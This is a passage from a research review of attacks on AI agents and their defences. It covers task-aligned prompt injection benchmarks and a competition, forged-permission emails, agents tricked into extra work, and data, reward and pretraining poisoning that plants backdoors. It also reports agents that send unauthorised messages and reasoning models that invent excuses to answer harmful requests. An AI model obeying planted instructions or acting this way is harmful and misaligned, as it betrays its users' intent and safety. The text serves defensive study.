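The models in this study seem to have failed mainly because they didn't check the text for harm. Chu and colleagues asked six of them to do a safety check before translating 94 hateful texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful output fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models' rates fell below 5%. In more than 93% of cases, each model's decision to translate or refuse matched its own assessment of the text. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, often noted the danger in writing but continued anyway. But an instruction to check for harm also signals that refusing is acceptable, so it may have reduced the pressure to finish as well as drawing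 attention to the text.

Supplied text is also easier for outside filters to catch, because the harmful content is already in the prompt. OpenAI's moderation service blocked all 94 hateful texts that would otherwise have led to a harmful translation, as long as no harmless text surrounded them. When Wu and colleagues tested the same service on their incomplete programs, it let every prompt through.

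## Planted instructions that pose as part of an agent's task

A prompt injection can turn an honest user's task into a composite request by planting an instruction that adds a harmful component. In a task-aligned prompt injection, the attacker words this instruction as a step that the user's task requires. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes injections that imitate helpful suggestions, system notices and refinements of the task.

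### One run, step by step

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a calendar example. A user asks an agent for the details of a dinner and film, including the room, and tells it to delete the event afterwards. The agent opens the event, and the harness adds the page's text to the model's input. An attacker has replaced the event's location with a notice that appears to come from an administrator and requires anyone viewing the event to accept some terms through a link first. If the agent clicks the link, it lands on a site the attacker controls, where it may read further planted instructions.

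The extra step looks ordinary because many websites make visitors accept terms, and an agent that gave up whenever this happened would be of little use. The request is separable from the task, since the agent could report that the location is missing, delete the event and ignore the link, but the attacker's wording makes it look inseparable.

If the harmful action is too unrelated to the user's task, the attacker can add steps that connect the two. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), the user wants to add a calendar event and the attacker wants the agent to send an email. The planted text first gives the agent a reason to search the user's emails, which makes sending one look like a natural next step.

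*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) tests a web agent whose stored plan the attacker could alter. It compares task-aligned instructions with ones inserted directly. On tasks that asked for an opinion, task-aligned instructions succeeded 94.7% of the time and direct ones 70.7%. On factual tasks, the rates were 18.7% and 0%. Most attackers have much less access to an agent than this, so the difference between the two versions is more informative than the rates themselves.

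Filters also have trouble detecting this kind of text. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act, and the other made a neutral request. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors saw only the emails, so they could not check the claims against what the user had authorised.

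### Why refusing the whole task is a poor defence

When a user attempts a jailbreak, refusing is often the right response because the request comes from the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a prompt injection the user's task is still legitimate. An agent that refuses to continue protects the user from the planted instruction but leaves the task unfinished. Refusing also lets anyone who can post a comment or send an email stop the agent from working.

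He and colleagues measure how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent completes the user's task despite the attack, and how often it completes tasks when there is no attack. A defence can improve the first measure but worsen the second. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, a filter called PromptGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 10.3%, but it also reduced the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task from 44.5% to 25.5%.

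### The TRAP benchmark

Korgul and colleagues built TRAP on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 planted texts, giving 630 runs for each of six models. Each text paired one of seven principles of human persuasion with one of five techniques for manipulating language models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

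| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

The average attack success rate was 25%. Llama 4 Maverick's low rate is not very reassuring, because it completes only 22% of ordinary tasks and may just be bad at using websites. Counting clicks is objective, but it doesn't show what the agents would have done on the attacker's site.

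Every persuasion principle appeared in the same number of runs, so their success rates are easy to compare. Attacks that appealed to what other people had done succeeded about 32% of the time, compared with about 18% for those that appealed to a shared identity. Among the manipulation techniques, giving the agent ready-made reasoning steps worked about 30% of the time, and telling it to ignore its earlier instructions worked about 15% of the time.

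The form of the attack mattered even more. In a controlled test on one email task, planted buttons succeeded in 46% to 66% of attempts, depending on the model, while hyperlinks succeeded in 6% to 9%.

In the most relevant test, Korgul and colleagues tailored the planted text to the user's task, changing at most 20% of the wording. For example, they replaced a general phrase about accessing content with one about accessing the meeting's details. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 runs on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a food delivery task. This is good evidence that small changes in wording can matter, but it covers only two tasks. Korgul and colleagues call these the most vulnerable tasks in the benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with success rates of 3.3% and 6.7% before tailoring.

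### The 2026 competition

People who revise their attacks can find weaknesses that fixed templates miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios the organisers designed, 18 involved agents with specialised tools, 15 involved coding and 8 involved operating a computer through its screen. The reported success rates exclude four scenarios from a preliminary round.

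Participants had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the final reply. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would get a normal-looking summary and miss the deadline.

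Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low partly because they count every attempt, even those that participants never submitted for judging. With repeated attempts, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

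The most successful strategy was to plant fake reasoning that looked like the agent's own, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the agent to suppress its safety checks worked in 4.1%, and offering rewards or threatening punishment worked in 4.0%. The average for all attempts was about 3.2%, so no strategy stood out by much, and some of the difference may be because skilled participants favoured certain strategies. One template worked unusually widely, succeeding with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel.

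Most of these framings claim authority over the agent and have little to do with the user's task. The harmful actions were related to what the agent was doing, but the organisers didn't vary how closely, leaving that to future work. The competition therefore can't show how much task alignment adds.

### When the task requires reading the planted text

An agent can sometimes avoid an attack by paying little attention to the text that contains it. WASP, an older benchmark for web agents, plants instructions in issue descriptions on GitLab, a site where programmers collaborate. In one task, the user asks the agent to comment that someone is working on an issue, which the agent can do without reading the description. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that WASP's original attacks no longer worked on recent models.

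They replaced the task with one that depends on the description. The agent has to post one comment if the issue mentions critical data loss and a different comment if it doesn't. With this task and stronger attacks, 17% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded. A prompt warning the agent about planted instructions lowered the rate to 8%.

The increase can't be attributed to the new task alone, because Nikolić and colleagues also gave the issues more convincing titles and rewrote the planted text, sometimes using a model to revise failed attempts. The new text typically presented the harmful action as something the agent had to do before it could post its comment. The 17% is also a rough estimate, since it is based on only 12 attacker goals.

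Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, found a much larger difference on newer models. They used 42 WASP-based tasks that an agent could complete without reading the planted text, and 65 tasks from another benchmark in which the planted text claimed that a harmful action was necessary. Attacks succeeded on 4.8% of the first group and 46.2% of the second with Qwen3.8-27B, and on 7.1% and 38.5% with GPT-5.6-Luna. Some of the gap may be due to differences in the two groups' websites and harmful actions. A cleaner test would keep the page and planted text the same and change only the user's task.

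Stronger models did better on a small set of hard cases. Seip and colleagues ran ten tasks through Anthropic's computer-use service with its normal safeguards. Claude Opus 5 completed all ten and resisted every attack. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two attacks, each time sending a sales report to someone whose email address resembled a colleague's.

### Making an agent think it hasn't finished

Agents usually decide for themselves when a task is complete, using the same model that reads untrusted pages. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used planted text to make agents keep working. For example, an attacker might invent a progress score of 60% and ask for 100%, or demand that the agent verify each claim and then verify the verification.

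LoopTrap is another form of reward hijacking. It distorts the agent's own judgement, whereas in programs whose checks demand harmful data, the attacker controls the signal of success through a validator. The extra steps can be as innocent as consulting another source, so a filter that looks for harmful actions would miss them. The harm is the wasted time and computing cost.

Xu and colleagues tested ten handwritten attack strategies on eight models and 60 tasks, running each combination five times. They divided the number of steps an agent took under attack by the number it took without one. The average ratio was 2.33, so a task that normally took 10 steps would take about 23. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The most effective strategy, which averaged 2.71, was to praise the agent's progress and encourage it to continue. An automated version,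 which probes an agent's weaknesses and then writes attacks that target them, averaged 3.57 and reached a maximum of 25.

Tasks with a clear way to check the answer were less affected. A fake system instruction multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology tasks but only 1.68 on mathematics. This suggests that an external test of completion would help, although many tasks don't have one. A step limit would cap the extra steps, but it would also stop some runs before the user's task was finished. In TRAP, 639 of the 3,780 runs reached the 35-step limit after the agent encountered the planted text, though weaker models may sometimes have got stuck for other reasons.

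### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can train a model to treat instructions differently depending on their source. In an instruction hierarchy, the operator's instructions rank above the user's, and text from tools and web pages ranks lowest. The model learns to ignore a lower-ranking instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. In a related approach, Meta SecAlign's developers trained a model on pairs of answers, one that obeys a planted instruction and one that ignores it, to make the second more likely.

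He and colleagues tested this method with six attacks that revise the planted text based on the agent's responses. On Qwen3-4B, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 32.1% to 12.5%. The method did little or no harm to ordinary work. Without an attack, task completion rose from 61.9% to 64.9% on Qwen3-4B and fell from 48.5% to 46.4% on Llama-3.1-8B.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found side effects that these measures miss. They asked agents to summarise emails without authorising any replies. Llama 3.3 70B replied anyway about half the time, and the SecAlign version did so 85% to 88% of the time. In another test, the user also asked for warnings about suspicious content. Both versions ignored every planted instruction to send an email, but the original model flagged 89.8% of them and the SecAlign version flagged only 54.6%.

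An agent also can't tell from an instruction's source alone whether the user wants it followed. People ask agents to deal with colleagues' requests or follow installation guides, and an agent that ignored all outside instructions could do neither. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a case in which one email from a colleague contained two requests. The user had authorised the agent to handle one, such as creating a support ticket, but not the other, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. Both requests came from the same person, so ranking instructions by source could not separate them.

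In 100 such scenarios, GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. All three usually completed the authorised part. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The models were evidently able to complete the authorised part without sending the message, but some needed the user to state the limit.

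### Checking each step against the user's task

Another defence checks whether an instruction serves the user's goals. This helps because an attacker can reword the planted text but can't change what the user asked for. *The Task Shield* (2024) is an early version of this defence.

With a method called RETA, He and colleagues train the agent itself to make this check. They first train an attacking model to write successful planted instructions, with an extra reward for using strategies that the existing examples don't cover. They then train the agent on these attacks, with separate rewards for avoiding the attacker's task, completing the user's task and reasoning well before each action. The reasoning has to identify any text meant to redirect the agent and explain how the next action follows from the user's task alone.

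On Qwen3-4B, RETA reduced the average success rate of the six adaptive attacks to 2.9%, compared with 12.5% for Meta SecAlign. Each attack used only 40 cases, so these figures correspond to 7 and 30 successes out of 240. Under attack, the agent completed 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA and 69.2% with Meta SecAlign. Without an attack, it completed 60.8% with RETA, slightly below the undefended model's 61.9%. Writing out the reasoning also makes every run slower and more expensive.

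The hard case is a task that takes some of its details from outside text. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill. He and colleagues found that RETA sometimes rejected such information and abandoned the user's task along with the attacker's. In other failures, the agent described a planted instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway, much like the agents that noted a danger before booking the spa session. The reward for avoiding the attacker's task depended on how the whole run ended, so it didn't directly train the agent to match each action to the reasoning before it.

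### Hiding untrusted content

Nikolić and colleagues keep planted text away from the agent. A site's owner labels the parts of each page that other people can write, and software replaces them with placeholders. If the agent needs information from a hidden part, it sends a question to a separate model that can read the text but can't act. That model can reply only with true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so a planted sentence can't reach the agent.

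None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded against this defence. In 100 ordinary tasks on purpose-built websites, agents did about as well with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Some GitLab tasks needed free text, such as a contributor's name, which the agent could receive only after the user approved it.

The protection depends on accurate labels. When Nikolić and colleagues left only the element containing the planted text unmasked, 6% of attacks succeeded. The language model they used to write labels missed between 0% and 8.5% of the types of untrusted element on three real sites. Automatic labeling did much worse for Seip and colleagues, leaving 37% to 44% of untrusted free-text elements visible on their pages, although they defined untrusted content more broadly.

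Their own system hides everything except what it can identify as the site's own content. It let no untrusted free text through in 160 hand-labelled screens, and no attack on the agent succeeded. But it hid more than half of the trusted elements on web pages. Agents using it completed about 50% of ordinary web tasks, compared with 91% or 92% without it, and used 4.2 times as many tokens even with caching.

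Masking can still fail when the attacker changes a detail of a step that the user requested. Suppose a user asks an agent to invite a colleague to a particular project. The agent can't see the projects' names, so it asks the separate model whether each one is the right project. If an attacker can trick that model into answering yes for the wrong project, the agent sends the invitation there. Masking doesn't prevent this because the attacker doesn't need to get an instruction through to the agent, and a false yes is still an answer of the permitted type.

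Seip and colleagues address this with a system that checks such details against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the user's contacts. In 78 tasks where the planted text supplied a false address, link or similar detail, undefended agents used the false detail in 38.5% to 43.6% of them. The system never did, and it completed about as many of these tasks as the undefended agents. But some details have no independent source. If a user asks for a laptop with a certain feature, the seller's description may be the only evidence that the laptop has it.

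### When the claimed step may be genuine

Sometimes an honest message and an attack look exactly the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the approval is real, but not if the sender made it up.

If the agent can't check whether a claim is genuine, it receives the same information in both cases, so it must approve the refund with the same probability, p. It then pays a fraction p of the false claims and blocks a fraction 1 − p of the genuine ones. An agent that pays only 10% of false claims will also block 90% of genuine ones. Better reasoning can't improve this trade-off, because the email doesn't contain the missing fact. The argument applies only to claims the agent can't verify, and it doesn't show how common those are.

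Current agents are often fooled even when they have more information to judge by. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to get an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message that its user had not authorised. The attacking model could revise each email up to 15 times, in three separate attempts, and it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. It most often forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email. The assistant then treated the forged permission as the user's instruction, although it had correctly identified a simpler version of the email as a prompt injection.

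A digital signature or a check against the department's records could expose a forgery like this. The agent could also ask the user, but Seip and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests start accepting them without looking.

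## Training data and rewards that tie harmful behaviour to task success

A planted instruction works only if the agent reads it during a task. An attacker who can influence training may not need one, because the model can learn the harmful behaviour as part of doing the task. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training procedure. Many of these attacks install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual word.

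In task-coupled poisoning, the model learns the harmful behaviour together with how to do an ordinary task correctly. The poisoned data are useful, so a developer has a reason to keep them, and the model does well on tests of the ordinary task.

### How a reward reinforces a harmful step

Suppose an attacker has slipped a user's request to sort a customer list and write a phishing email into the data for reinforcement learning, where an automatic check tests only the order of the list. Of the model's four answers, the two that include the email and a sorted list earn a reward of 1, and the two that refuse everything earn 0.

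A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against the others in its group. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here both are 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Each answer's tokens all share its advantage, so training reinforces the email along with the sorting and makes refusals less likely.

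A developer who spots the problem could cancel the reward for the two answers that contain the email. All four answers would then earn the average reward of 0, so every advantage would be zero and the model would not change. (Software usually adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Canceling the reward removes the incentive to write the email, but it doesn't teach the model to sort the list without writing the email, because none of the four answers did that.

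If one of the refusals had instead sorted the list and declined the email, it would now be the only success, with an advantage of about +1.73 compared with −0.58 for each of the others. So cancelling the reward can teach the safe answer, but only if the model already writes it sometimes.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, tested an attack that ties harmful behaviour to task success during training. They attached harmful requests to problems in mathematics, science and programming, with a trigger that set rules for the answer. A model that refused the harmful request also stopped before solving the problem, so it received no reward. Unlike an attacker who sets the success signal while an agent is working, this attacker does not alter the check on the answer, but the attack still amounts to reward hijacking because the attacker's prompts determine what the model must do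 to pass.

The researchers added 200 poisoned prompts to between 8,000 and 13,000 ordinary problems. They always included the trigger when they measured harmful answers. The table gives the results for mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers before training | After clean training | After poisoned training | Benchmark score, clean | Benchmark score, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
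| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

The trigger has little effect on a model that has not trained on the poisoned data, so it is not simply a jailbreak prompt. Benchmark scores would not reveal the attack. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the 200 poisoned prompts alone produced harmful answers 66.5% of the time, which means that the 8,000 clean problems did not dilute their effect.

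The attack works only if the model occasionally writes a harmful answer, because four refusals would all earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

### PoisonForge

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, but it can also tie harmful behaviour to task success, because the model learns to reproduce an example answer in full, including anything an attacker has added. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works with harmless additions. The poisoned answers were competent poems or stories that mentioned a particular year, animal, place or person. An attacker could use the same method to promote a product or a political claim.

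Each training set had 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples came from one of three writing tasks: a poem based on a title, a story based on a short summary, or a story based on a list of facts. The attack was meant to work whenever anyone asked for that kind of writing, so it used no special trigger word. Sun and colleagues trained 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The addition was either a fixed word, such as "Guatemala", or anything from a category, such as the countries of Central America. They also varied the number of mentions and the length of the answers.

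On poems of about 500 words, the trained models included the attacker's content 38.8% of the time on average. With the most effective of 16 versions of the attack for each model, the rate ranged from 57.1% to 91.5% and was above 70% for 11 of the 12 models. An attacker could expect rates close to these higher figures only after testing several versions on a similar model.

The content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average, and by at most 3.4. A developer who checked only unrelated tasks and benchmark scores would probably miss the attack.

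Repetition made the biggest difference. With a fixed word, poisoned examples that used it five times succeeded 57.7% of the time, compared with 26.0% for those that used it once. Longer answers weakened the attack. For a single mention of a fixed word, success fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the added word makes up less of a longer answer. Dilution can't be the full explanation, because moving the word into the first fifth of the 1,000-word examples raised success with years from 13.2% to 45.6%, although the word's share of the text was about the same.

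Some models learned a general rule from the ten poisoned examples. When the examples mentioned seven different years from a longer list, the models went on to use 39 different years on average. They generalized much less well with celebrities, mostly repeating two or three names from the examples.

The attack also worked better when the user's request left the model more freedom. The average success rate was about 39% for poems, where the input was typically a three-word title, compared with 22.0% for stories based on a summary and 12.3% for stories based on a list of facts.

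These numbers call for caution because almost all of them come from LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. When Sun and colleagues updated all the weights, average success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They suggest that full training spreads the poisoned signal more thinly, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower, so the weights moved in smaller steps.

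The other concern is how often an unpoisoned model would produce the same words. Sun and colleagues report that the original models never did so on the ordinary tasks. But an unpoisoned model may well mention birds in a poem, so some of the successes with animals may not be due to the poisoning.

Developers would still have to choose the poisoned data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies data they would have a reason to choose, because it raises a benchmark score while installing a backdoor. In one case, the backdoor made the model refuse harmless questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses. Across three tasks, two small models and five ways of getting the data into training, scores always rose and the backdoors worked at least 82% of the time. The backdoors survived even when another model wrote new training examples from the poisoned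 ones and a filter removed close copies.

The rise in scores is less impressive than it sounds because, for two of the three tasks, the comparison was with a model that had no extra training, and clean data on the same subject would probably have helped too. The incentive is therefore strongest where a developer can't find a good clean dataset.

### Backdoors planted before an agent exists

Developers usually choose the source of their fine-tuning data, but pretraining data come largely from the open web, where anyone can publish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could cause a harmful action in an agent that the developer builds much later, using only clean data.

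They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers) and GRPO on tasks with automatic checks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

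One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an honest user's request without the attacker's help.

Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command, while others looked like ordinary technical writing and stated that the command belonged with the trigger. The technical writing was far more effective. With the file-path trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 runs on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% when the poison was imitation conversations. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% for technical writing and zero for imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the written statements act like knowledge, which the agent can use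 in situations that look nothing like the poisoned text.

The 92.7% reflects 32 attempts per prompt. If every run were independent and every prompt equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per run would produce it. That lower rate is still alarming for a widely used agent, because a single success could give the attacker control of someone's machine.

Clean training barely affected the backdoor. With the file path, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. A likely reason is credit assignment. If the trigger never appears in the clean tasks, the model never runs the harmful command there, so training can't penalize it.

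The controls strongly suggest that the poisoned training data caused the behaviour. Agents trained without it never produced the command, even when the trigger was present, and poisoned agents produced it in at most 0.06% of runs without the trigger. Poisoned and clean models were about equally capable.

The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% on the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. All three models are tiny by commercial standards, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at larger sizes. When the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, or 0.0005% of the text, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though they trained only one model at that level. Because filters would have to catch almost every poisoned document, Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's commands before they run.

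### Poisoned feedback

An attacker can also poison the comparisons that developers use to train a reward model. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr described a backdoor in which someone paid to compare answers prefers the harmful one whenever the prompt contains a secret word, such as "SUDO". The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly when the word is present, and the assistant then learns to write them. According to *GREAT* (2025), this attack and similar ones needed to poison as little as 1% to 5% of the data.

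Later work suggests that adding clean data does little to protect a model, even though it lowers the percentage of poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

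*SilentCall* (2026) reached the same conclusion from 161 training runs on a small agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, but runs with about 1,000 or more often did. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour began to appear without the trigger, which would make it easier to notice.

These thresholds don't transfer from one attack to another. Ten examples were often enough to get a year into a poem, and 200 were enough for Guo and colleagues' attack. *SilentCall* required the backdoor to work at least 90% of the time, a much higher success rate than either of the other attacks had to reach.

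Some companies also train on ordinary users' votes on answers. Users can't write the answers or decide how the company uses the votes, which seems to limit what an attacker can do. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who gets the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a false or unsafe one, then upvotes the bad one. The choice is random because the attacker can only upvote a bad answer that the model sometimes gives, and votes would change little if the model already gave it every time.

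In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The model then answered questions that contained none of the attacker's instructions. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, it chose the false description 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%, and was still 73% with 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones.

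The false facts mostly disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words, showing up in only 16% of answers even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Insecure code appeared far more often. In 60% of open-ended solutions, the model wrote a program that fetched the requested data but skipped a check on the server's identity. This is the clearest case of task-coupled poisoning in the study, because the unsafe line is part of code that does what the user asked. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behaviour a model can already produce than to replace facts it has learned.

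The effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, the false description of the animal appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that the two methods gave comparable results. They used 7-billion-parameter models and artificial feedback logs rather than a live product, where a company might filter out suspicious votes or limit how much one user can contribute.

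### Training a model directly for harm

Someone who controls the whole training process can download an open-weight model and reward it for harmful answers, without hiding the harmful behaviour inside a useful task. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies harmful answers for the model to copy. Both methods used the same 4,000 harmful prompts and similar computing resources. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

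| Training | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | School mathematics | Expert questions with a harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, low learning rate | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, medium learning rate | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, high learning rate | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

Supervised training either left many refusals in place or damaged the model's other abilities. Reinforcement learning removed more refusals and left the model about as good at mathematics as before, so the resulting model is more useful to a criminal. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model wrote itself, while supervised training trains it to imitate answers from an existing dataset. Better answers in that dataset might have narrowed the gap.

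TokenBuncher, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, exploits the need for variation. If a model gives the same refusal every time, all its answers earn the same reward and the attacker's training has nothing to reinforce. The defence reduces the entropy of the model's responses to harmful prompts:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the next token is v, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of about 0.69, while a 99% chance of one and a 1% chance of the other gives about 0.06. Feng and colleagues prove that the strength of the training signal can't exceed a constant times the square root of the average entropy, so the signal approaches zero as the responses become completely predictable.

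A second component deals with an attacker who manages to shift the model anyway. It spreads a small amount of probability at random over tokens the model would otherwise almost never use. Any attacker's training that makes unlikely tokens more likely also amplifies this noise, which turns the answers into gibberish.

Across three models and four reinforcement learning algorithms, models protected by TokenBuncher gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time after the attack, compared with at least 26% for models protected by defences designed for supervised attacks. TokenBuncher had little effect on performance in mathematics or general knowledge. The protected 7-billion-parameter model still answered 96.0% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, down from 98.4% before protection.

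The defence was weaker against unfamiliar prompts. When the attacker trained on harmful requests wrapped in roleplay and invented scenarios, the rate rose to about 14%. Adding some of these prompts to the defensive training brought it back below 1%. An attacker can also begin with supervised fine-tuning, which does not depend on variation between answers. In Feng and colleagues' tests, this restored some harmful behaviour but reduced the model's abilities.

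The rigidity that protects the model could also hinder developers. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to complete the legitimate part of a harmful prompt only if some of its answers already do so, and a model that always gives the same refusal never produces such an answer. Feng and colleagues showed that ordinary training on school mathematics still worked, but this did not test training on harmful prompts.

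### Refusals lost without an attacker

Even training that nobody has tampered with can weaken refusals. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) examined open models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, programming and similar subjects. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests in StrongREJECT. Afterwards, the rates were between 60% and 95%, although the judge used a fairly low threshold for counting an answer as harmful.

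The models often generated excuses for helping with harmful requests. Asked how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model suggested that the user might be a security professional, though the user hadn't said so, and then gave a plan. In more than 85% of such cases, the model had already described the request as harmful or illegal. The behaviour appeared after supervised training, reinforcement learning and a mixture of both, and as few as 1,000 training examples could cause it. Yong and Bach found none of the typical excuses in the open training data of one affected model, s1.1, so the model had not simply copied the excuses from that data.

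Yong and Bach prevented most of the damage by retraining s1.1 with 50 added examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on reasoning tests. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse for helping before the refusal.

A study of poisoning therefore needs a clean control, a model trained in the same way on the same ordinary data but without the poison. Without one, researchers may attribute damage from ordinary training to the attack. In Guo and colleagues' mathematics experiment, Llama 3 8B's safety score on prompts without the trigger fell from 27.6 to 22.6 after clean training and to 22.1 after poisoned training, so the poison accounted for little of the drop.

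It is hard to predict how much training on harmless data will increase harmful answers. The increase was less than two percentage points in Guo and colleagues' mathematics runs and more than 50 in the models that Yong and Bach examined. Feng and colleagues compared harmful training methods but did not include a model trained on harmless prompts for the same length of time, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the harmful material from that of fine-tuning itself.

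## Harmful aims built from harmless parts

A harmful request placed among harmless ones is still harmful by itself, so a careful check of every request could find it. An attacker can avoid that check by dividing a harmful project into tasks that each look acceptable. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude this way to break into organisations' computer systems.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

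Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Seeking information of intelligence value, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

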